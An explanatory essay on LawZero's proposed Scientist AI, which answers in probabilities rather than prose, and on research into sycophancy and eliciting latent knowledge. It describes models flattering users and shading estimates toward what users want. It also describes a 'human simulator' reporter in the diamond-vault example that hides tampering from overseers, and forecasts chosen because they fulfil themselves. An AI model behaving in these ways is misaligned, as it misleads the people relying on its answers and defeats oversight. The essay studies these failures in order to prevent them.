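# Probabilities on propositions versus free-text answers as protection against imitated human behavior

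## Why a model of the world might answer in probabilities instead of prose

Scientist AI is a proposed AI system that answers questions with probabilities instead of free text. A user submits a statement about the world, and the core of the system returns one number, its estimate of the chance that the statement is true. Computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads the work at LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in Montreal in June 2025. The design responds to the way today's chatbots learn. Their training starts with text written by people, who often flatter, hedge and persuade, so a system can pick up those habits along with the facts. It can express them much more easily in prose than in a single number.

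### What next-word training teaches

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, begins by learning to predict text. Training software shows the model a passage up to some point and adjusts it so that the word that really came next gets a higher probability. For a passage of words $w_1, \dots, w_T$ the usual penalty is

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}),$$

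where $p$ is the probability the model gave to each word after the words before it. This penalty is a proper scoring rule, a way of grading probabilities under which reporting one's actual probability gives the best expected score. So next-word training already rewards a kind of honesty, but the honesty is about words. Suppose nine in ten forum posts that begin "Here is my first poem" get praise as their first reply. The best possible next-word model will put about 90% on praise, and the quality of the poem will matter only so far as it mattered to the people replying.

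LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a plain-language introduction to the design, makes the same distinction. The probabilities a language model computes internally measure how likely one continuation is compared with another, not how likely the claim in the input is to be true.

*The Scientist AI*, LawZero's 2026 non-technical overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, describes two problems with training a model to predict human text. The first is that people write to get something done, so a model that predicts their text well has learned how people pursue goals through language. The second is that much of what people write is false. If the internet filled up with pages declaring the Earth flat, a model trained on them would repeat the claim, and every additional copy would make the problem worse.

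A model can repeat a human error even when it has learned the right answer. If the prompt is the opening lines of a flat-Earth pamphlet, the best continuation is more flat-Earth pamphlet. The same model has also had to predict astronomy textbooks, so its parameters may well hold the right answer and produce it when the prompt looks like an exam. Researchers call the task of getting at the stored answer "eliciting latent knowledge". This argument is based on the training objective rather than an experiment, but it is hard to see how next-word training alone would make the model give the right answer in both cases, since the penalty doesn't depend on which text is true.

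Chatbots then go through further training that rewards the answers human raters prefer. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, the fullest technical account of the design, suggest that this training amplifies the effects of imitation. In their view, imitation plausibly gives a model human-like drives, and rewarding approval then selects for outputs that influence the rater. Sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear, can come from either stage, so a fix for imitated flattery may not reduce flattery learned from rewards.

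### From raw text to a released answer

A proposition is a statement about the world that is either true or false, even if nobody yet knows which. LawZero's usual example is "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030". "Hello!" and "Red is the best color" are not propositions.

The pipeline starts with contextualization, which rewrites the training data so that every record is marked as either a verified fact or a communication act. A communication act records that someone said or wrote something and leaves open whether it is true. Suppose the raw data contain a rain gauge's readings for past New Year's Days and a travel blog with the line "It always pours in Montreal at New Year", under which a reader has commented "So true, great post!" The gauge readings go in as facts, in what LawZero calls factual syntax. The blog line becomes a record that the blog stated on a certain date that it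 always pours, and the reader's comment is recorded in the same way. Bengio and colleagues reserve the factual mark for direct measurements, outputs of executed computations and proven statements. They treat nearly everything else as a communication act, with source, venue and date attached. Even a false claim, such as Ptolemy's that the Sun revolves around the Earth, then yields a true record, because he did write it.

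Whether the blogger was right becomes a latent variable, something not observed directly, whose probability the system infers from what it does observe. Bayes' rule shows what this buys. Write $C$ for the claim that it usually rains in Montreal at New Year, and $B$ for the record that the blogger wrote so. Then

$$\frac{P(C \mid B)}{P(\neg C \mid B)} = \frac{P(C)}{P(\neg C)} \times \frac{P(B \mid C)}{P(B \mid \neg C)}.$$

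If the blogger would have written the line whether or not it was true, because it sounds good, the last fraction is close to 1 and the record barely changes the odds. A thousand bloggers copying the first one barely change them further. A cautious meteorologist's statement has a larger fraction and changes them more, so each record has to keep the details of its source. Next-word training has no such step, so each copy of the sentence makes the model more likely to produce it.

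The line between factual statements and communication acts is less clear than their definitions suggest. LawZero lists "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as a factual statement, though it is a conclusion scientists drew from many studies, not a measurement, program output or theorem. Bengio and colleagues let designers mark some scientific statements as factual but also treat published theories as communication acts. Someone therefore has to decide which well-supported conclusions to mark as factual in the data, and the Predictor will take those decisions as given.

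The Predictor takes a proposition $y$ and a context $x$ and returns one probability, $Q(y \mid x)$. It is trained to match the posterior, the probability of a proposition after a starting belief is updated on all the data by Bayes' rule. In LawZero's illustration, the Predictor gives rain in Montreal a probability of 0.05, which should rise if the context is "southern Quebec is having an unusually warm winter". The training penalty reaches zero only when $Q$ equals the posterior on every question. Training must also never reward the Predictor for the effects of its answers on the world, a condition LawZero calls consequence invariance. This condition addresses the approval-seeking that comes from human raters, while contextualization addresses imitation.

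Bengio and colleagues call such a Predictor honest in a narrow sense. Its probabilities should be calibrated, so that about 70% of the claims it gives a 70% probability are true. These probabilities also should not depend on what anyone will do after reading them. An honest Predictor can still be wrong if the data are thin or the starting belief is bad.

The Explainer proposes natural-language statements that bear on the question, such as "A warm front covers Montreal that day", and the Predictor gives each one a probability. A deployment layer then decides whether to release the Predictor's answer to the user. It releases the 0.05 probability of rain. In a contrasting example from LawZero, a user asks whether certain steps would yield at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, but the system also estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure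 would lead to harm, so the user gets only the symbol "noprediction".

Contextualization also gives the Predictor practice on the factual form in which users will question it. The Predictor might otherwise get little of this practice, because nearly all the records outside mathematics and measurement are communication acts. Whenever a record reports someone's claim, the design requires the Explainer to include "the claim is true" among the possible explanations. The Predictor has to put a probability on it, and training adjusts that probability according to how well it helps explain the rest of the data. The hope is that one fact about the weather explains thousands of remarks more simply than a separate theory of each remark.

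The Predictor can still forecast what people write. Bengio and colleagues argue that anyone could recover ordinary next-word prediction from it by asking for the probability of the statement that a half-finished text continues with a given word. Imitation thus remains available to anyone who asks for it in the right form, and the protection comes from keeping the question of what a person would write separate from the question of what is true.

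It is still unclear how firmly training can keep the two apart. LawZero says that the Predictor "never learns to imitate" goal-directed or deceptive patterns in human writing. The technical paper is more cautious and lists as premises that still need testing both that factual explanations dominate and that factual syntax carries over to informal subjects.

### From oracles to Scientist AI

The idea of making an AI safer by restricting it to answering questions is older than chatbots. In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), the philosophers Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom discussed how to control and use an "oracle", a question-answering AI. Restricting the oracle's output is a natural next step, because an oracle that can say fewer things has fewer ways to influence its reader. Bengio and colleagues place that paper in a tradition of trying to contain a fully formed superintelligence.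 They want to constrain the training instead, so that the system is unlikely to develop preferences at all.

A published forecast can change the thing it forecasts, as when an election prediction shifts votes, so a system graded on accuracy could gain by picking forecasts that make themselves come true. Fornasiere and colleagues take a remedy from a later oracle paper, Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke's *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017). During training, the system is asked only hypothetical questions, such as what the probability of an event would be if it were to answer 0.3 or 0.6. Its grade then doesn't depend on the effects of a real answer. Getting accurate replies to such questions is still an unsolved problem, according to the overview.

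*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, February 2025) proposed Scientist AI, a system made of a world model, which generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. The system was meant to explain human behavior scientifically rather than copy it. LawZero's 2026 overview calls the two main parts the "estimator" and the "generator", which correspond to the Predictor and the Explainer. The July 2026 technical paper supplied the definitions above and a theorem that bounds the probability of training a dangerous Predictor. The bound is small only if dangerous Predictors are rare among those with similar training error and training does not favor them. The paper argues for both conditions but does not establish them for any concrete system.

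### What exists so far

No one has publicly reported training a Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues specify contextualization "solely at the level of requirements", describing what the rewritten data must look like without giving an algorithm to produce it. They leave the empirical work to the future, and LawZero's press release for the paper, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), also describes experiments that the team proposes. LawZero's *Research* page lists one experimental study, which tests whether existing language models can detect tampering with their internal activations. The page also omits the July paper, so the absence of a trained system from it is weak evidence that none exists. But LawZero does not appear to have published any experiment on a trained Predictor between July and early December 2026.

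In September LawZero (2026) announced a commitment of up to 300 million Canadian dollars from Canada and Germany, so money is not the obvious obstacle. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a Canadian magazine piece from November, the organization plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, which would watch other AI systems and block harmful actions.

The Predictor is supposed to start from random parameters, because an existing language model would bring its imitation training with it. Training from scratch takes a lot of compute. Bengio and colleagues also suggest an experiment that fine-tunes an existing model on contextualized data. This would take less compute and would be a harder test of the claim about imitation.

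The nearest available evidence comes from ordinary models. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) independently tested whether the probabilities given by seven of them fit together, a property that Scientist AI training is meant to instill. For example, the chance of rain must equal the chance of a warm day times the chance of rain on a warm day, plus the chance of a cold day times the chance of rain on a cold day. Some of his test items look much like contextualized data: they give reports on a claim from a few sources, each with a track record, and the model must infer which source is careful. He asked for each probability in a separate call, so that the model could not base one answer on another. The probabilities from GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were inconsistent by only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points on average. Other models did much worse when the evidence was expressed in words like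 "usually" and the claim combined several smaller claims. On those items Claude Haiku 5.5 was off by 0.80 in log-odds, which is a gap of almost 20 percentage points near 50%.

So the best current models can already produce fairly consistent probabilities on small, self-contained problems, without any of LawZero's training. Larger inconsistencies also went with larger errors in all seven, so checking consistency is useful where nobody knows the right answer. But it can't show whether a model is imitating people, because a model could give perfectly consistent probabilities for what a well-read person would believe.

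A numerical answer may not be a safeguard by itself, because any chatbot will state a probability on request, and the figure may be whatever a person would have typed. A Predictor's number will also usually reach the reader through a renderer, meaning any component that turns probabilities into words, from a fixed template to a chat model. It is unclear whether the form of the output adds any protection. The marked data and the training target might provide all of it, or restricting the output to probabilities might stop some imitation that they let through.

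## Flattery, hedging and persuasion in a sentence and in a number

Flattery, hedging and persuasion can each affect the wording of an answer or the answer itself. Flattery can be praise for the person asking, or an estimate raised to please them. Hedging can be vague language such as "it depends", or a probability pulled towards 0.5 so that nobody can call it badly wrong. Persuasion can be a well-chosen anecdote, or a number skewed to get the reader to act. Giving only a probability removes the praise, the vague language and the anecdote, but the number can still be wrong for any of these three reasons.

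In their 2025 paper on Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues note that a professional sports pundit may deliberately make underconfident predictions to avoid losing credibility if they turn out wrong. Such a forecast can be a hedge even if it contains no vague words. A probability of 0.5 is a hedge when the evidence supports a more confident number, but someone who knows nothing about the two teams should give 0.5. Recognizing a hedged, flattering or manipulative number therefore requires some idea of what the evidence supports.

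The tone of a prose answer can vary independently of its content. LawZero's *Your AI sounds confident but that doesn't mean it's right* criticizes chatbots for keeping the same calm, polished tone whether they are right or making things up. It also cites a finding by UC San Diego researchers that AI summaries of customer reviews shifted the overall tone in more than a quarter of cases.

### A restaurant forecast

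Suppose a user has put their savings into a small restaurant that opens in March 2027, and asks a chatbot whether it will succeed. The alternative is to ask for the probability of the proposition "The restaurant will still be trading in March 2030". Say the evidence supports 0.45. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

| Part of a typical chat reply | What it does | What happens with only a probability |
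|---|---|---|
| "What a wonderful idea, your passion really shows" | Praises the user | It disappears |
| "Restaurants can be tough, but anything is possible" | Avoids committing to an answer | The words disappear, but 0.45 could become 0.48 |
| "Many famous places began with one oven" | Persuades with a selective example | The example disappears, but the number could be higher to encourage the user |
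| "You have a very good chance" | Raises the estimate | It could survive as 0.60 |

Because 0.45 is below 0.5, hedging and flattery both raise it. A reported 0.48 could come from either, or from ordinary error, and telling them apart takes more questions. A system that hedges would also lower a forecast of 0.9 towards 0.5, while a system that flatters would give the owner a higher number than it gives a rival who hopes the place will close.

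Giving only a probability removes the flattery, but it also removes useful things a good adviser might have offered, such as sympathy for someone with all their savings at stake or a question about the lease. The proposition also replaces "succeed" with "still trading in three years", which could be true of a restaurant that loses money every month.

### Measuring wording and content separately

Most early tests of sycophancy checked whether a model would agree with a false statement, such as that Nice is the capital of France. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tests personal advice, where there is often no agreed right answer, by measuring how far a model goes to protect the user's self-image. Its benchmark, ELEPHANT, separates linguistic expression from content, much as the restaurant example does. It classes emotional validation ("it's completely understandable that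 you feel this way") and indirect language as expression, and accepting the user's assumptions and endorsing the user's conduct as content.

For the final version of *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) put 3,027 advice questions to 11 models, including GPT-5. As judged by GPT-4o, the models validated the user's feelings in 72% of replies, compared with 22% of replies written by people. They were indirect in 84%, compared with 21% for people, and accepted the user's framing in 88%, compared with 60%.

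A bare probability would remove the validation and the indirect language, but not necessarily the acceptance of framing. If the context given to the Predictor includes "the location is excellent", the resulting probability is calculated as if that were true, unless the system records the claim as something the owner said.

Another ELEPHANT test comes closer to a bare answer, since the models could reply only with a label meaning "at fault" or "not at fault". It uses posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues took 1,591 posts in which readers had judged the poster not at fault, and had GPT-4o rewrite each story from the other party's side. On average, the models labeled both parties not at fault in 48% of the pairs, with rates of 15% for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 22% for GPT-5 and 68% for Llama 3 8B. Cheng, Lee and colleagues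 (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that even one sycophantic exchange made people less willing to take responsibility.

These labels had no room for sympathy or tact, so restricting the output was not enough to remove the sycophancy. The 48% may overstate it, because a rewritten story can make both parties look reasonable. A label also exaggerates small biases. If exactly one party is at fault, the two parties' probabilities of being blameless should add up to 1. A model that gives each party 0.55 has a total of only 1.10, but its labels will clear both. Newer kinds of model may also do better. In *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, Wang found less moral sycophancy in the reasoning model DeepSeek R1.

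Wording was also easier to correct than content. Cheng and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3 8B on pairs of replies to make each behavior less common. On the advice questions, validation fell from 59 percentage points above the human rate to 12 below it, and indirectness fell from 73 above to 4 below. Acceptance of framing barely changed, going from 30 points above the human rate to 32.

Social and factual sycophancy can move in opposite directions. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested the same three open models at each stage of training. Their factual test measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer to a math or medical question after the user objected. In SmolLM3 3B, this rate fell from 65.9% after next-word training to 42.6% in the finished model, while the score on the ELEPHANT measures of social sycophancy rose from 41.2% to 74.5%.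 OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B changed in the same directions. These are small models, and the comparison with the starting point is rough because a model that has only had next-word training often gives incoherent replies.

Nearly all of the social increase had happened by the end of instruction tuning, when a model learns to imitate example replies, before any training on human preferences. This supports LawZero's focus on imitation, but developers often generate these replies with other chatbots, which may already have learned to please raters.

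Praise is the easiest part of flattery to remove by switching to numbers, and it is separate from agreement. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) counts agreement as sycophantic only if the model gives the right answer when asked neutrally, but counts exaggerated praise whether or not the user is right. In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) measured how far the praise in a reply exceeds what the user's contribution and expected ability warrant. Congratulating an engineer on simple arithmetic is excessive by this measure, while congratulating a five-year-old is not. They found excessive praise in 12.0% of replies from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 15.1% from GPT-5.4. Sonnet's rate was 41.9% on moral reasoning and 0.3% on chemistry. Switching to probabilities would therefore remove the most praise in subjects like moral reasoning, where checkable propositions are hardest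 to write.

However, warmth isn't always flattery, so ELEPHANT's validation figures are hard to interpret. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, applied ELEPHANT's validation scorer to pairs of equally warm replies that reached opposite conclusions, and it flagged both replies. Their own test has one score for sycophancy, including unearned praise, and another for whether the model acknowledges the user's feelings and choices. A simulated user sends five messages and adjusts the pressure in response to the model's replies. Across eight current models, sycophancy failure rates ranged from 26% to 64% in the 390 conversations designed to test it.

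Instructing models to put accuracy first cut the sycophancy rate from 27.4% to 3.1% for GPT-6 Astra and from 64.4% to 7.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Current models can therefore avoid much of the sycophancy while still writing prose, at least in a test like this. But the rate at which Gemini failed to acknowledge the user rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. This trade-off is most extreme when the answer is only a probability, which leaves no room for acknowledgment.

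### One correct number for each question

A chatbot could answer the restaurant question with any of countless acceptable paragraphs. If its training rates two of them equally, something else can settle which one it writes, including the effect on the reader. Bengio and colleagues argue in the 2025 paper that Scientist AI would have no such choice. It would hold many theories of the world at once, weight them by how well they explain the data and how simple they are, and average their predictions:

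$$P(y \mid x, D) = \sum_h P(y \mid x, h)\,P(h \mid x, D).$$

Here $D$ is the data, $x$ the context, $y$ the proposition and $h$ a theory. Suppose two theories about the restaurant are equally well supported. In one, the location draws steady trade and the chance of survival is 0.7. In the other, it doesn't and the chance is 0.2. The average is $0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.45$, so an answer of 0.60 is a mistake even if it would encourage the owner.

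"Correct" here means correct given the system's starting beliefs and data, so a system with different starting beliefs would have a different correct number. The argument rules out picking an answer for its effects, and it depends more on the training target than on the form of the output. A chatbot that answers with a whole-number percentage from 0 to 100 has 101 options, and next-word training doesn't single out the one that matches the evidence.

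There are two exceptions even in theory. One is a question with an impossible condition, such as the chance that the restaurant makes a profit given that it closed in 2028 and also traded without a break until 2030. The conditional probability $P(y, x)/P(x)$ is then zero divided by zero, so any answer satisfies the training objective. Bengio and colleagues therefore want to exclude inconsistent questions.

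The other exception is the self-fulfilling forecast. Suppose the owner's bank reads the forecast before deciding on a loan. It refuses the loan if the forecast is 0.2, which makes the restaurant's chance of survival 0.2, and lends if the forecast is 0.7, which makes the chance 0.7. Either forecast would be accurate, so the system could choose between them. The remedy is again to ask a hypothetical question, here about what would happen if the answer had no influence.

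### The probability of an event and of a sentence

The argument also requires the probability to belong to the event, and not to a sentence that describes it. Bengio and colleagues insist on this distinction, and paraphrases show why it matters. The restaurant has a 0.55 chance of closing. Suppose that people who report a closure write "it closed" half the time, "it went out of business" 30% of the time and "it shut its doors" 20% of the time, while everyone who reports survival writes "it is still trading". A perfect predictor of the report would give these probabilities:

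- "it closed": 0.275
- "it went out of business": 0.165
- "it shut its doors": 0.11
- "it is still trading": 0.45

"It is still trading" is now the most likely sentence, although closing is the more likely event. The probabilities of the three closure sentences still add up to 0.55, but only because everyone in this example reports what happened. Real writers report what interests them or what they think readers want to hear, so a local paper will cover a closure but not a restaurant that stays open.

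Sentences also get less probable as they get longer. Adding "sadly" to "it closed" makes the text less probable but doesn't change how likely the event is. Probabilities of events combine more usefully. If the location has a 0.5 chance of drawing steady trade, and the restaurant has a 0.7 chance of surviving if it does, the chance of both is $0.5 \times 0.7 = 0.35$. Bengio and colleagues want to evaluate whole chains of argument this way, which they say is impossible with the probabilities of the words that express them.

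The Predictor's propositions are still written in natural language, so two paraphrases of one fact are different inputs, and it has to learn to give them the same number. This allows another consistency check like the ones Potash ran. If the Predictor gives 0.41 for "the restaurant will still be trading" and 0.53 for "the restaurant will not have shut down", at least one estimate is off by at least six percentage points. If the more flattering phrasing regularly gets the higher number, the wording is affecting the estimate.

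### How approximation lets errors back in

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a trained network will only approximate the correct probability. Training might miss a good theory entirely, or find it but get some details wrong. They suggest confidence intervals around the answers to account for the smaller errors, and they expect more computing power to bring the network closer to the correct value. They also compare its immediate answers to human intuition, which they describe as prone to bias and vulnerable to manipulation, for example by advertising. To counter this, they propose letting the system work through explanations before it answers.

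Training may be a weak defense against small distortions. Suppose the penalty is the squared difference between the forecast $q$ and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. If the correct probability is $p$, the expected penalty is

$$p(1-p) + (q-p)^2.$$

If the correct probability is $p = 0.45$, giving that answer has an expected penalty of 0.2475. Answering 0.60 adds 0.0225, but answering 0.48 adds only 0.0009. Any smooth penalty that is lowest at the correct value is similarly flat nearby. A system could therefore raise thousands of forecasts by three points with almost no increase in its average training penalty, and some of those forecasts would change a decision.

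Random errors would make the Predictor's forecasts less useful, but the risk of flattery comes from errors that lean towards what people want to hear. Consequence invariance should keep training from rewarding such errors, and LawZero argues that adding "I believe" to a question would not be enough to make the system sycophantic. But the forecasts could lean that way even if training doesn't reward it, because people wrote most of the records the Predictor learns from. If those people are too optimistic about new restaurants, some of their optimism could end up in the estimate.

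## How imitation can shape the probability itself

A probability of 0.45 looks the same whether a program worked it out from evidence or picked it up from the way people talk. Which one happened depends on how the program produces the number and what counted as a right answer in its training.

### Three ways to get a number out of a model

The easiest way to get a probability is to ask a chatbot to write one. If a user asks whether the restaurant will still be in business in March 2030, the chatbot might reply "about 70%", which may just be the sort of figure people give in such conversations.

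Early experiments fit this explanation. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 and several weaker models how confident they were in their answers. The stated confidences were too high, mostly between 80% and 100%, and were usually multiples of five. Xiong and colleagues suggested that the models might be imitating how people express confidence. That is plausible, since people say "90%" far more often than "87%", but raters who prefer confident answers could also have caused some of the overconfidence.

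Another way is to read the probability that the model computes for the next word. Suppose the prompt ends with "True or false?" and the model gives 0.42 to "true", 0.28 to "false" and the rest to other words. Dividing 0.42 by 0.70, the total for the two answers, gives 0.6. Nobody has to write this figure down, so the habit of rounding doesn't affect it. But 0.6 is still a forecast of a word. In the training text, questions like this often come from exams and quizzes, and the number estimates how often the answer key would have "true" as the answer.

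On trivia the answer keys are nearly always right, so the difference between predicting the key and predicting the truth hardly matters. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions when the questions were suitably formatted. Training on human preferences could undo this calibration. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows good calibration on an exam after next-word training and much worse calibration after the later stages. On a contested subject there is no answer key to predict, and the probability a model assigns to "true" may depend mostly on who tends to answer such questions.

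The remaining option is to train the number itself with a proper scoring rule. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) did this with written confidences in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. Their model wrote its reasoning, an answer and a confidence. The answer scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and the reward was that score minus a penalty, the squared difference between the confidence and the score. Rewarding right answers alone made calibration worse. Adding the penalty made it much better without lowering accuracy, even on kinds of questions not in the training set.

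So a chatbot can write a well-calibrated probability as text, and overconfidence is not inevitable. LawZero's Predictor would also be trained directly to produce its probabilities, with the posterior as the target. The harder problem is that Damani and colleagues had correct answers to grade against, which nobody has for many questions.

### What a scoring rule rewards

Suppose a developer collects 1,000 claims about home remedies. Clinical trials show that 300 of them are true, but the model has no way of telling the true ones from the rest, so it gives them all the same probability $q$. The logarithmic scoring rule charges $-\ln q$ for a true claim and $-\ln(1-q)$ for a false one. The average penalty is

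$$L(q) = -0.3\ln q - 0.7\ln(1-q),$$

and its slope is

$$L'(q) = -\frac{0.3}{q} + \frac{0.7}{1-q}.$$

The slope is negative below $q = 0.3$, zero at 0.3 and positive above it, so 0.3 gives the lowest penalty. The same steps work for any other truth rate, which makes the rule proper.

Answering 0.3 gives an average penalty of 0.611 nats, the unit for penalties that use natural logarithms. Answering 0.5 raises it by 0.082, to 0.693, while answering 0.9 raises it by 1.03, so the rule penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than hedging.

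Now suppose the developer can't afford clinical trials. For each claim, the developer instead asks one randomly chosen person whether they agree and uses the reply as the label. Half of the people asked agree. The model, the claims and the scoring rule are unchanged, but the best answer is now 0.5.

| What the label records | Average penalty for answering 0.3 | Average penalty for answering 0.5 |
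|---|---|---|
| The claim is true | 0.611 | 0.693 |
| A person agrees with the claim | 0.780 | 0.693 |

Training on the survey labels would push a model that began with the right answer away from it. The model that answers 0.5 is also perfectly calibrated against the developer's records, since people agreed with half of the claims. Someone who sees only the number cannot tell that it measures agreement.

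Bengio and colleagues (2025) say that careful calibration alone does not prevent deception or bias. In their example, a training text contains the sentence "AI will never surpass humans". A model can learn exactly how often people write this without learning whether it is true. Adding "only make true statements" to the prompt doesn't solve this, because some people who receive that instruction lie or make mistakes, and a good imitator will do so at the same rate.

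### Sycophancy as movement beyond the evidence

Whether a probability is sycophantic depends on how far it rises when a user says, for example, that they believe a remedy works. It should sometimes rise, because the user may know something.

Suppose the probability starts at 0.3. Users like this one say they believe a remedy works 60% of the time when it does and 40% of the time when it doesn't. The likelihood ratio of the user's opinion is then $0.6/0.4 = 1.5$, and Bayes' rule gives

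$$\frac{0.3}{0.7}\times 1.5 = 0.643, \qquad \frac{0.643}{1+0.643} = 0.39.$$

The opinion justifies raising the model's probability from 0.3 to 0.39. Raising it to 0.6 would be justified only if the opinion were evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3.5. Sycophancy in a probability is the part of the change that exceeds the Bayesian update, in this case from 0.39 to 0.6.

For a different user, 0.6 could be too low. If a pharmacologist believes in 90% of the remedies that work and only 10% of those that don't, the likelihood ratio is 9 and the right answer is 0.79. If a user's opinions are unrelated to the truth, the ratio is 1 and the probability shouldn't change. A test that counts every change of answer as sycophancy would therefore penalize a model for correctly updating on the pharmacologist's opinion.

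A calibration check can miss this kind of sycophancy. Suppose a system is asked about equal numbers of remedy claims and gardening tips, and 30% of the remedy claims and 50% of the gardening tips are true. Half the users believe each claim, and their beliefs are unrelated to the truth. A sycophantic system adds 0.1 to the correct probability for believers and subtracts 0.1 for doubters, so it answers 0.4 both to people who believe a remedy claim and to people who doubt a gardening tip. Exactly 40% of the claims that get 0.4 are true, so these answers look perfectly calibrated, yet each is off by 0.1 in the direction the user wanted. A squared penalty would detect the error, but the average penalty would rise by only 0.01.

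The Bayesian test is hard to apply in practice because somebody has to supply the likelihood ratio. An experimenter can estimate it from the user's track record, if there is one. Asking the model how often such users are right tests only whether the model is consistent, and a model that overestimates its users' accuracy would pass. A simpler check is to attribute the same opinion to a stranger with the same expertise. If the probability moves further when the opinion is attributed to the user, the difference is probably due to sycophancy, whatever the correct likelihood ratio is.

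Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani (2024), in *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, studied how users' suggestions affect a model's certainty. They varied whether the suggestion was correct and how confident the user sounded, and found that the effect depended heavily on the user's confidence. Some of this dependence could be legitimate, because confident people may be right more often.

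Katherine Atwell and colleagues (2025) compared models' probability updates with Bayes' rule in *Quantifying Sycophancy as Deviations from Bayesian Rationality in LLMs*. The models they tested did not update as the rule requires, and a user's view shifted their probabilities significantly towards the outcome the user favored. This shift sometimes moved the models further from the Bayesian answer, but in a few cases it moved them closer, as can happen when a model generally gives too little weight to evidence. Changes in Bayesian error were also only weakly related to changes in forecast accuracy, so a developer who tracks accuracy alone could miss the problem.

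Those models are now old, and Potash's consistency test suggests that the best current models can do much of the arithmetic. Some of its items already combine reports from several sources. Making the user one of those sources would show whether the models still weigh the evidence correctly when the user hopes for a particular answer.

### Reporting the truth or reporting what a person would believe

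Training on true labels works only where somebody can find out the truth. Developers would most like to use a very capable system on questions that people can't check, but they have no labels for those questions. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is hard because trainers can't grade the model's reports on such questions, even if the model internally represents the correct answer.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduced the problem with an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. An AI controls the vault's machinery by predicting what the security camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, then choosing a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences would keep the diamond safe, but others would let a thief take it while the camera went on showing a diamond. To predict the video in the second case, the AI must in some sense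 have worked out that someone will tamper with the camera.

The developers therefore add a second output, called the reporter, which uses the AI's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it on simple cases in which people can see everything that happens. Two very different reporters would do equally well:

- The direct translator looks up what the AI has worked out about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
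- The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from watching the video.

In simple cases a person's conclusion is correct, so both reporters give the same answers and receive the same penalties. They differ only when people can't detect the tampering. The direct translator then reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is still there. If the people who label the training cases make any mistakes, training will favor the human simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes.

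Asking for probabilities doesn't protect against imitation. The direct translator could give the diamond a 2% chance of still being there, while the human simulator gives 98% because that is how sure a guard would be after watching the video. Both answers are single numbers, and no scoring rule can distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator on cases where they give the same probability.

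The human simulator is also closely related to the sycophants of the previous section. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* illustrates this with a model that calculates what its questioner is most likely to believe. When asked for an important superintelligent insight, the model replies that the questioner's outgroup causes all problems.

One idea for telling the reporters apart is to reward answers that vary more. The human simulator says "yes" whether the diamond is safe or the video merely looks good, while the direct translator says "yes" in the first case and "no" in the second. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes how this reward could fail. A reporter could use the AI's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick among stories that fit the video. Its answers would vary a lot but contain no information about the diamond beyond what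 a person could see.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved theorems about this problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In one example, an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect, and a model learns to predict the labels. Even if every label is right, the model could have learned either to recognize correct code or to predict the engineer's verdict. The two would give different results only later, on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to find.

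Their first result is that when an evaluator makes mistakes that a model can learn to predict, every model that performs optimally under that evaluator copies the evaluator, mistakes included. The survey of home remedies is a simple case, since the best possible model reports agreement. The second result is about an evaluator who makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. If training doesn't favor any of the models that perform optimally on the training cases, it may produce one that copies the evaluator.

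The second result shows only that training may fail to produce an honest model, not how likely failure is. It doesn't apply to a training method that favors honest models for some other reason, such as their simplicity. Friedl and colleagues also define an honest answer as the value the model considers most probable, so they don't address reported probabilities themselves. They do say that their results apply to non-agentic systems like Scientist AI. Francis Rhys Ward co-wrote both their paper and LawZero's July 2026 paper.

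Another approach is to skip the model's answers and look for the truth in its internal activations. Burns and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to do this without labels. Their method trains a small program, called a probe, to turn the activations for a statement and for its negation into two probabilities, which have to add up to about 1 and can't both be 0.5. The researchers hoped that truth would be the feature that best met these conditions.

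Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, showed that other features meet these conditions just as well. In one experiment, they took movie reviews and added a randomly assigned opinion from a character named Alice about whether each review was positive or negative. The probe often learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive. Her opinion meets the conditions perfectly, because if she thinks a review is positive, she doesn't think it is negative. Farquhar and colleagues also proved that any feature that flips when a statement is negated meets the conditions perfectly.

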